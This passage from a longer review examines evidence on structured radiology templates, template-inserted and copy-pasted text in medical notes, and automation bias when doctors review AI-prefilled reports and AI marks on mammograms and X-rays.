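The most rigorous experiment on radiology templates found that menus made reports worse. In *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation* (2009), Johnson, Chen and colleagues had 34 residents report the same 25 brain MRI scans twice, four months apart. All the patients had a suspected stroke. Everyone dictated free text in the first round. In the second, 16 residents dictated again and 18 used commercial software with menus. A specialist in brain imaging scored each report out of 100.

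| Score and group | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text both times | 91.4 | 92.4 | +1.0 |
| Accuracy, free text then menus | 91.5 | 88.7 | −2.8 |
| Completeness, free text both times | 67.8 | 71.7 | +3.9 |
| Completeness, free text then menus | 68.7 | 54.3 | −14.4 |

The free-text group improved slightly, perhaps because the residents had seen the cases before. The menu users' change in score was 3.8 points worse than the free-text group's for accuracy and 18.3 points worse for completeness.

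AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports* reports that the researchers assigned the residents to groups at random and briefed all of them beforehand on what a good report should contain. Before reporting each scan, the residents watched a video in which Johnson explained her own reading of it, so they did not have to find the abnormalities themselves. The experiment therefore measured how well they could put known findings into a report, and did not test whether menus help or hinder the search for abnormalities.

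This may be why the result differs from the neck study's. A checklist helps mainly by reminding people what to look for, and the briefing and videos had already done that for everyone, so the residents had the software's disadvantages without that benefit.

Only eight of the 18 menu users answered a survey about the software. Six of them liked the general idea, but the main complaints were that the software took too long and did not let them write what they wanted. In an example from Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a resident would choose "small", "globus pallidus" (a structure deep in the brain), "left" and "infarct", and the software would produce the sentence "A small infarct is present in the left globus pallidus." Anyone used to dictation could say that in a few seconds. A resident who has to assemble every sentence this way has good reason to leave out minor ones.

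The menus included every feature that counted towards the score. The residents still left many out, so the software evidently did not require an answer for each. Baptist Hospital's web form for pathologists, which showed a warning for every skipped item, produced complete reports. Johnson's result is therefore stronger evidence against restricting how people may describe a finding than against requiring them to cover it.

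There are other reasons for caution. The residents had much more practice with dictation than with the software, and might eventually have done as well with it. Johnson scored all the reports herself and could probably recognise sentences built from menus, but she said in Medical Xpress' *Structured reporting software creates less complete and accurate radiology reports* (2009) that the result was "the opposite of what we expected", so any bias towards her expectations would have favoured the software. The company that made the software had closed by then, and newer products may be easier to use.

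### Software that does the scoring

Menus worked much better in a study of thyroid ultrasound, where software calculated a score from the radiologist's answers. Radiologists rate lumps in the thyroid gland with a points system called TI-RADS. They add up points for each suspicious feature, and the total puts the lump in one of five categories. The category and the size of the lump determine whether the radiologist should recommend a biopsy, a later scan or nothing.

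Diagnostic Imaging's *Structured and Automated Reporting Can Eliminate Thyroid Ultrasound Errors* (2020) describes how a team at Duke University compared four templates. Four radiologists each reported 20 ultrasounds with every template. With the most advanced template, the radiologist entered the features and software did the rest.

| Error | Free text | Minimal structure | Full structure | Full structure and automatic scoring |
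|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong points for a feature | 7 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong total | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong category | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendation | 17 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| Any of these | 22 (27.5%) | 23 (28.8%) | 15 (18.8%) | 0 |

Full structure without the software nearly eliminated wrong points and totals. But it hardly reduced wrong recommendations, because the radiologists still had to apply the rule that combines category and size. The software applied that rule for them and also saved time, averaging 180 seconds per report compared with 210 to 240 for the simpler templates. Eighty reports without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

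All of these are errors of calculation, which a reviewer with the scoring rules could find by checking the report for consistency, without seeing the scan. This check would not find an error of judgement. Suppose a lump is 1.2 cm across, solid (two points), darker than the tissue around it (two points) and taller than it is wide (three points). Its seven points put it in the highest category, where a lump of that size needs a biopsy. If the radiologist misjudges the shape, the software will correctly add up four points, choose the category below and recommend only a later scan.

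That report would have no calculation errors, but the patient would miss a biopsy. The AI's dosing recommendation has the same weakness, since 45 mL/min is the correct clearance for a man who weighs 56 kg. Automatic calculation is worth having because it prevents arithmetic errors. But people may be less inclined to question the inputs to a score that is always added up correctly.

### Errors in a department that used templates for almost everything

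Cincinnati Children's Hospital moved nearly its entire radiology department to report templates. According to a summary on Stanford Health Care's website, staff created 228 templates within two years, covering 94% of the department's examinations. Auditors checked 223 reports in 2011, and all of them followed the required format.

For a separate audit in *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports* (Hawkins, Hall and colleagues, 2014), two radiologists compared the text of 644 reports with recordings of their colleagues' dictation. AuntMinnie reports that 37% of the reports contained an error. About half of the errors were minor grammar or punctuation mistakes.

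The same two radiologists had earlier checked 311 reports from before the change, when the department used simpler templates. The share of reports with a non-grammatical error fell from 33% to 26%. Omissions that changed the meaning of a phrase or sentence affected 3.5% of reports before the change and 1.2% after it.

Templates themselves cause another type of error. Many radiology templates start with standard sentences for a normal scan, which the radiologist is supposed to change when something is wrong. If a radiologist dictates that the left kidney has a cyst but forgets to delete "The kidneys are normal", the report contradicts itself. Such leftover statements affected 3.9% of reports under the old templates and 0.8% under the new ones. The department had spent 18 months writing the new templates and kept only the statements needed for diagnosis, which may explain the drop.

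A careful reader can notice a leftover template sentence that contradicts the dictation. But if the radiologist never looked at the kidneys, "The kidneys are normal" stays in the report and nothing contradicts it. Hawkins and colleagues could not have detected this, because they compared the text with the recording and did not re-read the scans. This problem is more serious when an AI system writes the standard text for each patient.

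### What the receiving doctor takes in

Doctors who order scans have reasons to like standard sentences. AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports* cites an earlier study in which half of the clinicians believed that if a report didn't mention an organ, the radiologist hadn't looked at it. Including a line for every organ prevents that suspicion. But these clinicians will probably also assume that the radiologist checked any organ described as "normal", even if the template supplied the word.

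The article is mainly about a memory test by Bryan Buckley and colleagues in Dublin. They sent an online survey to members of two Irish medical colleges, and 148 doctors, surgeons and medical students completed it. Participants read four invented reports and answered multiple-choice questions about each. They read in the survey's introduction, *Structured Radiology Reporting*, that they could spend as long as they liked on a report but could not return to it after moving on. Participants recalled 82.7% of the critical findings in structured reports and 65.1% of those in unstructured ones.

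The apparent benefit of nearly 18 points mixes the effect of structure with the difficulty of the cases, because no report appeared in both formats. The structured reports were about a brain MRI and a chest CT, while the unstructured ones were about the heart's arteries and the abdomen. Participants did worst on the heart report, where only 51% identified both critical findings, a lung nodule and damage to the heart muscle. A lung nodule is easy to overlook in a report about the heart, whatever its format. The researchers could have separated the effect of structure from the difficulty of the cases by writing each report in both formats and giving each version to half of the participants.

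Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck (2005), in *Free Text Versus Structured Format*, used a stronger design, randomly assigning 16 senior medical students to read reports on 12 cases in free text or a structured format and answer ten questions on each case. The students were no faster or more accurate with the structured reports, although they strongly preferred them. The group was small, but the researchers calculated that the test could have detected even small differences.

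Both results may be right, because Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck measured how well readers could extract facts from a report, whereas Buckley's participants had to rely on memory. Headings may help people remember findings even if they don't help them look findings up. Memory matters less to an overseer who has the AI's report on the screen while deciding whether to approve it than to a surgeon who reads a report hours before operating. Neither these tests nor the prostate quiz measured whether readers would notice a false finding.

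### Sixty-three studies, one randomised experiment

Nobel and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2020 and found 63 relevant papers, 44 on structured layout and 19 on structured content. Most reported some improvement. Only Johnson's experiment, reported in two of the papers, reached the review's highest level of evidence. Her second paper found that the menus did not make reports clearer to the doctors who received them either.

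The other studies usually changed several things at once. Before introducing a template, a typical team searched the literature or met with experts to decide what a report on, for example, rectal cancer should contain. The radiologists then got both a new form and a newly agreed list of what to include. Reports improved, but the list alone might have improved them as much. In some cases the experts who chose the items also judged the reports, so a report scored well for containing what they had asked for.

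Nobel and colleagues suspect that the agreed content may matter more than the form. Johnson's experiment partly supports this, since her free-text group had been briefed on the same content and wrote better reports than the menu users. The review also suggests that the right kind of template depends on the task. Menus may suit a simple task with few possible answers, such as describing a thyroid lump, while a complicated brain scan may need headings with room for the radiologist's own words. The Duke and Johnson results fit that pattern, but they came from different tasks, software and measures of error.

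## Note fields required for payment, and copied text

In pathology and radiology, doctors or their professional bodies usually decided what a template should contain, but insurers heavily influenced the notes for ordinary patient visits in the United States. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays more for complex visits. From 1995 its reviewers judged a visit partly by how many body systems the doctor's note covered.

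The numbers come from the *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services*. A "review of systems" is a set of questions about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body, such as the eyes, the skin and the digestive system. For the fullest type of history, a doctor had to review at least ten. A general physical examination had to include findings on at least eight of 12 organ systems. Medicare's administrators and the American Medical Association explained in CPT Assistant's *Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services Questions and Answers* (1995) that doctors did not formally have to follow the guidelines. But reviewers would use them after payment to verify that the doctor had provided the service.

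Suppose the man with pneumonia first came to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. His doctor would listen to his heart and lungs, but might see no reason to look in his ears or test his reflexes. The guidelines let her use clinical judgement to decide which organ systems to examine, but a note covering two systems supported a smaller bill than a note covering eight.

The guidelines also made the extra body systems easy to write up. A doctor could record the relevant answers and note that all other systems were negative, and could write just "normal" for a part of the body unrelated to the complaint. Templates in electronic records, like those in radiology, can now insert normal findings for every system at once. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record-Based Intervention on Documentation Practices* cites an estimate that American notes are nearly four times as long as those in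 other countries, and payment and compliance rules are the suspected reason.

### Observed visits and finished notes

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, measured how much of this text was true. They followed trainee emergency doctors at two teaching hospitals, with ten patients per doctor at each. Observers in the room, most of them specially trained undergraduates, marked each step of the examination on a form, while two recorders captured the conversation. The people who counted the body systems in the finished notes did not know what the observers or recorders had captured.

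The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. When they learned its real purpose, three of the 12 withdrew, citing privacy. That left nine doctors and 180 visits.

| | Review of systems | Physical examination |
|---|---|---|
| Systems documented per visit (median) | 14 | 8 |
| Systems observed per visit (median) | 5 | 5.5 |
| Documented systems that observation confirmed | 755 of 1,961 (38.5%) | 760 of 1,429 (53.2%) |

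The examination figures include only entries that imply a visible action, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope. They exclude entries like "respirations unlabored", which a doctor can judge from across the room.

The figure for symptoms depends on how one reads the blanket statement that all other systems were negative, which appeared in 97 of 177 notes. Berdahl and colleagues took it to mean that the doctor had covered all 14 systems. When they ignored it, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. Doctors who used the statement had discussed a median of five systems, compared with four for those who listed every system separately, but it let them claim many more than they had discussed.

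Some of the unconfirmed entries may have been true. An observer without medical training can miss a quick look at the throat. A supervising doctor also signed each note and might have examined the patient when no observer was there. The 1995 guidelines allowed the review of systems to come from other staff or a form completed by the patient, provided that the doctor confirmed it in the note. On the other hand, when a symptom could belong to several systems, the researchers favored the doctors by assigning it in whatever way raised the number discussed and lowered the number documented.

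### Irrelevant fields

The researchers also compared the unconfirmed examinations with the reason for each visit. This table gives the number of documented examinations of each region that observation did not support:

| Patient's complaint | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdominal or genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose and throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
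| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

When a patient had an abdominal or genitourinary complaint, the doctors had nearly always done the examination they documented for that region, but usually not the ear, nose and throat examination documented in the same note. Across the whole table, observers could not confirm 7 of 101 documented examinations of the region the patient had complained about, compared with 75 of 155 for other regions.

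Observers overlooking brief throat examinations is unlikely to explain the pattern, since they confirmed all eight examinations when the complaint concerned the ears, nose or throat. More likely, doctors did the checks they thought the patient needed and filled in the rest from the template. This box-filling was concentrated in fields that were required for the note but unnecessary for the patient's problem.

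Payment probably contributed, but the study cannot prove it. The doctors documented examining about nine and a half systems per patient on average, slightly more than the eight required for a general examination. The researchers did not collect billing data, however, and habit or fear of a lawsuit could also lead doctors to keep a long template.

The sample was small, with nine doctors from one training programme. Each behaved similarly at both hospitals, which suggests habit more than one hospital's pressures. Some doctors also withdrew from the study, and if those with less accurate notes were more likely to withdraw, the true figures are worse than the published ones.

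When a patient comes in with stomach pain, a false entry of "ears normal" does little harm that day. But it stays in the record, worded just as it would be after a real examination. If the patient goes deaf in one ear a month later, the next doctor may conclude that the ear was healthy at the first visit. Entries relevant to a patient's complaint were not fully reliable either. About one in ten heart and lung examinations recorded for chest pain or breathlessness had no support.

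On the cancer report forms, "not applicable" counts as a complete answer, so pathologists can answer honestly when a field doesn't apply. Under the 1995 guidelines, "not examined" did not count towards the eight systems. An AI report template could repeat this mistake by requiring alternatives for every recommendation, even a routine dose reduction that has no serious alternative. Accepting "none considered" would make the other entries more informative.

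### After the requirement ended

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced in *Finalized Policy, Payment, and Quality Provisions Changes* (2019) that it would require a history and examination only "as medically appropriate". Doctors could choose the billing level based on the difficulty of their decisions or the time they spent. The change took effect for office visits in January 2021. It did not apply to emergency departments, where Berdahl's team had worked, until January 2023, according to *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*.

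If payment alone had kept the notes long, they should have become shorter under the new billing rules. Healio's *Billing code updates intended to reduce EHR time* (2022) reports that Nate Apathy and colleagues compared the last four months of 2020 with the first four of 2021 for 303,547 clinicians at 389 organisations. Notes grew by an average of 24 characters, and the time spent writing them fell by about four seconds per visit. Over the same period, the share of visits billed at the highest level rose by 1.85 percentage points to 10.1%, a relative increase of almost a quarter, so clinicians or their billing staff evidently knew about the new rules.

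Four months is a short time to change habits, as Apathy acknowledged in a blog post for Penn LDI, a health policy institute. But notes were still growing two years later. In *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’* (2023), Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues analysed 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 outpatient clinicians using Epic's record software. The average note grew by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, from 4,628 to 5,002 characters, while the average writing time fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes.

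Notes got longer while clinicians spent less time writing them, which suggests that clinicians were typing a smaller share of the text. Organisations whose notes grew used more copying, while those whose notes shrank had cut back on both copying and automatically inserted text. However, about 40% of clinicians shortened their notes.

*Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) found that shorter templates accounted for 55% to 64% of the net reduction in note length among clinicians who shortened their notes soon after the change. Apathy pointed out that trimming a template saves little time, because the clinician never typed that text. So many templates may have survived because removing the extra systems takes some effort, even if only once, for little gain. When one medical centre offered doctors new, leaner templates, the most common reason they didn't use them was that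 they preferred their own.

Savings were similarly small in a second large record system. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, found that 18,392 doctors in four specialties spent 7 to 16 seconds less on notes per visit at the end of 2021 than a year earlier. Writing time had already been falling slightly before the rules changed.

Christine Sinsky of the American Medical Association, which had helped to design the change, responded to Apathy's results by saying that note length and writing time are imperfect measures of the burden on doctors. She argued that doctors no longer had to do the mental work of counting organ systems. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (2025) gives her argument some support. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues surveyed 87 primary care doctors at one medical centre, and 84% reported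 spending less time and effort on the review of systems. However, the doctors who reported the largest savings were not the ones whose measured writing time had fallen most, and the American Medical Association paid for the study.

None of these researchers repeated Berdahl's observations, so nobody knows whether the false entries became rarer. Note length is a poor substitute measure, because a doctor could replace an ear examination that never happened with a useful explanation of the diagnosis and leave the note just as long. Still, the early data showed no change in the amount of text from templates, copying or any other source, so ending the payment rule was evidently not enough to remove the text it had encouraged.

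### How much text doctors copy

Besides inserting ready-made text, doctors can paste in what they or their colleagues wrote earlier. For *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia searched 104 million notes about almost two million patients at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics. They counted text as duplicated if a run of ten words exactly matched an earlier note about the same patient. By that measure, 50.1% of all text was duplicated. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Almost half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

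A ten-word match can come from pasted text or from a template that inserts the same sentence at every visit, so not all of the 50.1% is copying in the strict sense. The method may also explain part of the rise. The collection began in 2015, and if the researchers compared notes only with others in the collection, there were few notes to compare the earliest ones with.

Epic's software avoids the problem by recording where each character came from. Michael Wang and colleagues used this feature to study 23,630 notes written at a San Francisco hospital in 2016, as Miller reports in *Copy, paste, repeat*. In a typical note, doctors and students had typed only 18% of the text and copied 46%. The software had imported the other 36%, such as laboratory results, from elsewhere in the record.

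Using the same feature at an intensive care unit in Oregon, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) found in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* that the copied share of trainees' notes grew from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the typed share halved to 9%. Supervising doctors wrote much shorter notes and copied no more than before.

Grattan's team then checked the copied text in 173 trainee notes against orders, drug records and test results. They found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one. One note included a sentence, copied from two days earlier, that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day. Another 86 errors were in a daily safety checklist. The trainees could paste in the previous day's answers, whereas staff who tick a surgical checklist without doing the checks must still click again for every operation.

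The error count needs some caution. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a copied plan that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. The reviewer saw only the copied text, so the doctor may have typed some of the missing items elsewhere in the note. The team also did not check typed text for comparison. Outdated statements are the errors most clearly linked to copying. There were only 58, but they were more common in notes with a larger share of copied text.

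### A drug that nobody ordered

*Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman who entered a teaching hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration after chemotherapy. She had had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, after a hip operation years earlier. The trainee wrote in the last line of the admission note that the patient would receive heparin, a drug that helps prevent clots, but never ordered it.

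The next day another team took over, and its trainee pasted the plan, including the line about heparin, into a new note. The same text went into the notes for four consecutive days, and a senior trainee and the supervising doctor signed each note. The woman went home without receiving a single dose of heparin. Two days later she came back short of breath, with a new clot in her lungs. Nobody compared the notes with the record of drugs given until she returned.

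Copying did not cause the original mistake, and heparin does not prevent every clot. But each new note made an old plan look like that day's treatment. A trainee who had to write the plan from scratch might have opened the drug record to see what the patient was taking. The two people who signed the notes were real overseers, but they missed the error day after day because the note was internally consistent and they would have had to look outside it to find the mistake.

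Readers can also mistake repeated text for confirmation. In *Sloppy and Paste* (2012), Hirschtick describes a man whose record listed a history of "PE", which an emergency doctor read as pulmonary embolism, but the man said he had never had one. The doctor traced the letters back nearly ten years to a note in which they stood for "physical examination". Someone had apparently pasted them into the medical history, and other doctors had kept copying them since.

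### Evidence of harm to patients

Cases like these show that copying can contribute to harm, but they don't show how often it does. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 publications and found sparse evidence of direct risk to patients. Only two of the studies linked copying to patients' outcomes.

The better known of the two, by Singh and others, covered 212,165 primary care visits. The researchers looked for patients who needed unplanned care within 14 days and found 190 diagnostic errors. In about 14 of these (7.4%), the doctor had pasted earlier notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes contributed to five of those 14 (35.7%), or 2.6% of all the errors. *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* (Dean, 2018) gives the 35% as a share of all the diagnostic errors, which is almost 14 times the share the study found.

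Five cases are too few to support a reliable rate, and the study had no comparison with visits that went well. Tsou and colleagues report that 10.8% of notes in a separate sample of 239 outpatient notes contained copied text, so 7.4% may be no higher than usual. The true number of harmful copies could still be higher than five, because the researchers would have missed any patient who did not return within two weeks.

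The other study, by Turchin and others, looked at advice on diet and exercise for people with diabetes. Patients whose doctors more often wrote new notes about such advice reached their blood sugar target sooner. Copied notes made no difference. Perhaps the doctors who pasted notes had not given the advice that day, which would make this another case of box-filling. But doctors who write a fresh note each time may also be more attentive in other ways.

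The malpractice insurer CRICO reports in *Copy and Paste Risk* that cases involving copied text are about 18% more likely to end in a payment than other cases involving electronic records. Copying may have led to worse care, or pasted notes may only be harder to defend in court. Grattan and colleagues cite research in which patients with more duplicated text in their notes had more readmissions and hospital-acquired infections. Sicker patients stay longer and give doctors more text to copy, so this is weak evidence that copying caused the harm.

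Taken together, the evidence is strong that copying carries outdated and false statements forward, and weak on how many patients suffer as a result.

### The case for copying

In a large survey cited by Tsou and colleagues, 82% of doctors said copying should continue, and nearly 80% thought it had improved the record of a patient's whole hospital stay, although a quarter agreed that it made mistakes in care more likely. A patient's past operations and allergies seldom change from one day to the next, and a doctor who retypes them may introduce errors. A copied plan also lets the next doctor follow the reasoning from day to day without opening earlier notes. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that a ban on copying could scatter information across the record and make it harder to find.

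Copying text may not save time overall. Grattan and colleagues cite studies of outpatient clinics in which it did not help doctors finish their notes sooner, even though pasting a paragraph is faster than typing it. Readers also lose time searching long notes for what has changed.

The risk of copying text depends largely on what doctors copy and whether they check it. Hersh would allow them to copy verified facts about the past but not a recent physical examination. Hirschtick suggests adding a dated statement that the doctor has reviewed the old history with the patient. In one small review of hospital charts, doctors had substantially edited nearly 90% of the copied notes. In another study, about 4% of note authors accounted for more than 80% of copied examinations, which suggests that feedback to a few people might do more good than a ban. But in a survey of 143 trainee dermatologists,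 83% admitted copying a patient history written by someone else without confirming it.

Tsou and colleagues recommend that software make copied text easy to recognise and its source easy to find. The source matters for AI recommendations too, because the dosing form's main safeguard was the date beside the weight. If doctors have pasted "weight 56 kg" into every note about the man with pneumonia, an AI system that searches his chart will find the figure in a note from this morning. It could then enter today's date on the form, and the doctor would see nothing wrong. To give the right date, the system would have to trace the figure back to the day someone last weighed him.

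## Medical reports drafted by AI and reviewed by doctors

A doctor who pastes an old note reuses text that a colleague once wrote about the patient. AI systems can now write a new report before the doctor has looked at anything, leaving the doctor to correct it. In a prefilled template, the AI has already answered every field, so the doctor can accept an answer by doing nothing but needs a click and a reason to change it.

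### Three ways to report a chest X-ray

Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, 2025) had eight people at a university hospital in Aachen report the same 35 chest X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart. Four were novices (two medical students and two residents early in their training), and four were residents with roughly two to four years' experience.

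In the first session, they typed free text. In the second, they used a template with eight lines, two for an enlarged heart and congestion, and six for fluid, opacities and collapsed tissue in each lung. In the third, they got the same template with an AI model's answers already filled in, which they could keep or change. The researchers told them the model was a work in progress and might make mistakes.

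| | Free text | Empty template | AI-prefilled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Findings present that readers reported | 84% | 87% | 90% |
| Findings absent that readers reported as absent | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Novices' time looking at the image | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |

The majority vote of six experienced radiologists set the right answer for each line. Most findings had five possible grades, from none to severe. The version of kappa used here penalises a wrong grade by the square of its distance from the right one, so "mild" where the experts saw nothing counts four times as much as "questionable". It then compares the reader's total penalty with the one to expect if the same grades had landed on the X-rays at random:

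**kappa = 1 − (actual penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)**

A kappa of 0.58 means that the penalty was 42% of the level expected by chance. The penalty was 40% of that level with the empty template and 29% with the AI's answers.

The template alone saved 51 seconds per X-ray. Adding the AI's answers saved another 12 seconds and accounted for nearly all of the improvement in agreement.

The time saving may be smaller elsewhere, because the readers typed their free text, as is routine in Aachen, whereas many radiologists dictate. In Johnson's experiment with brain scans, residents who were used to dictation complained that menus took too long. All eight readers also completed the three sessions in the same order with the same images. Khoobi and colleagues argue that memory played little part, because nobody got feedback and agreement did not rise between the first two sessions. This is a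 fair defence of the agreement scores but a weaker one of the times, since some of the novices had reported few or no chest X-rays before the study and would have become quicker with practice in any format.

Every line of the "empty" template started at "none", or at "normal" for the heart, much like the standard sentences for a normal scan in other radiology templates. By the experts' vote, about 59% of the right answers were "none" or "normal", and those took no clicks. The second session therefore tested a template together with normal defaults. A template with blank lines, which would force the reader to choose every answer, might have been slower and given different results.

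Novices reported more findings with the form than before. They caught 91% of real findings, up from 81%, but correctly reported the absence of a finding 57% of the time, down from 71%. A line about fluid in the left lung may encourage an inexperienced reader to see fluid that isn't there. When the form included the AI's answers, novices correctly reported absences 76% of the time.

Khoobi and colleagues conclude that structured reporting directs attention towards the image. The share of looking time that novices spent on the image rose from about 68% with free text to 74% with either template, but the number of seconds they spent on it fell by more than two thirds between the first session and the third. Readers also looked less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs with both templates. The study's template had no lines for those areas, or for a pneumothorax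 (air that has leaked out around the lung), which often shows at the top of the lung.

### What the agreement score hides

The AI alone scored 0.81. Readers who started from its answers scored 0.71, so on balance their changes moved the reports away from the experts' view.

We cannot tell from this how many of the AI's errors the readers caught. Suppose the AI fills in 1,000 lines and gets 100 wrong, and that 180 are wrong after the review. The readers may have corrected 60 of the AI's errors and changed 140 of its right answers to wrong ones, a detection rate of 60%. Or they may have corrected none and changed 80 right answers to wrong ones, a detection rate of zero. The kappa could be much the same in both cases.

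Khoobi and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the AI's answers and sometimes overrode correct ones. Six of the eight readers said afterwards that they had little trust in the AI. But readers who distrust the AI can override its correct answers without catching any of its errors. Comparing the AI's entry, the reader's final entry and the experts' answer line by line would show whether these readers caught errors. The researchers collected all three but reported only the totals.

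This result suggests that nobody should review the AI's work, but the model had learned from more than 120,000 X-rays taken at the same hospital and might do worse elsewhere. Kappa also measures how far a grade is from the right one, not how dangerous the mistake is. A review that slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having if it catches the few errors that would hurt someone.

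### Cancers the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, detected cancers. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without help, then six weeks later read the same 60 with commercial software that marks suspicious areas and scores each out of 100. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers without the software and 39% with it.

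The readers saw the same images with and without the software, so they still had everything they needed to find the cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the team thinks readers searched less when the software did not mark the right spot. Eye tracking gives this some support, but the change was small. In these cases, readers' eyes settled 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

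Readers may also have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round. That would explain why they caught fewer cancers and also recalled fewer healthy women for more tests. On 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21% without the software and 39% with it. However, Hall reports that readers' eye movements changed only in cases where the software was wrong, which suggests that readers did not become more reluctant across all cases.

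The scores may explain why false marks, surprisingly, made readers better at clearing healthy women. The software showed every mark that scored 10 or more, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly found something suspicious on it without the software, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, which helped in this case but would be harmful if the mark were on a real cancer.

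False marks can also mislead readers, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI.

When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers in that study called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. Together with the mammography result, this suggests that experience protects readers better from false marks than from missing ones, since a false mark gives an expert something to examine and reject.

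AI can still improve mammogram reading on average. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an experiment in which it did. Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 cancers and raises readers' detection of those from 80% to 90%, a gain of nine cancers. If their detection of the ten it doesn't mark falls from 71% to 39%, they lose about three. A trial that counted only total detections would show the net gain of about six but not the loss.

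### Advice before or after the doctor's own judgement

A hospital could hide the AI's answer until the doctor has formed her own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that a team led by Filippo Pesapane at a cancer institute in Milan tested this approach. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but still believable.

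The radiologists followed the AI's wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first, and revised a correct answer towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after giving their own. This difference of four readings could easily be due to chance. If each reading is independent, the data are consistent with anything from 12 percentage points more of these errors to 8 points fewer when the AI's rating comes first.

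The two figures also count slightly different things. The figure for radiologists who saw the wrong rating first includes errors they might have made alone, while the figure for those who saw it second includes only cases where they gave up a right answer. A good deal of harm therefore still occurred in this experiment when doctors committed to an answer first.

The AI was wrong far more often than a product in use would be, so these figures are not estimates of how often radiologists make mistakes at work. The two least experienced radiologists followed the AI's wrong first rating in 41.7% of readings and the two most experienced in 30.0%, but two people are too few to represent a level of experience.

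In a final round, the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the AI's rating. They then followed wrong ratings about half as often (17.8% of the time when the AI's rating was shown first and 17.2% when it was shown second). Practice may explain part of the improvement, because this round always came last and used the same mammograms. The benefit was also smaller after statistical adjustment, with an odds ratio of 0.56 for ratings shown first, compared with about 0.38 from the raw counts.

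In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane says that reading the images before opening the AI's output is the easiest protection against anchoring. His own team's figures give little support for this claim. Recording the first reading is still useful, because it lets a department see which answers its doctors changed after seeing the AI's and whether the changes were improvements. Pesapane also advises doctors to write a line about each disagreement with the AI, so that after a year they know where the tool fails on their own patients.

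Having doctors make their own judgment before they see the AI's may matter more for a drug dose than for a mammogram. A radiologist has the same image before and after the AI's advice. A doctor who must propose a levofloxacin dose before she sees the AI's has to look up the patient's weight herself, and may find that he now weighs 68 kg. The Milan experiment did not involve looking up data in this way.

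A doctor who fills in one field of a report correctly may still follow a wrong AI estimate in the next. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with AI estimates of cancer risk, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to match the AI's wrong estimate. If a template had separate lines for category and recommendation, software could flag some of these cases because the two lines would conflict.

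AI advice can also change how confident doctors are without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed the rating, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked about as often as they cited trust in it. A template that asks for the doctor's confidence after showing the AI's answer may therefore record trust in the AI.

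### Drafts with planted errors

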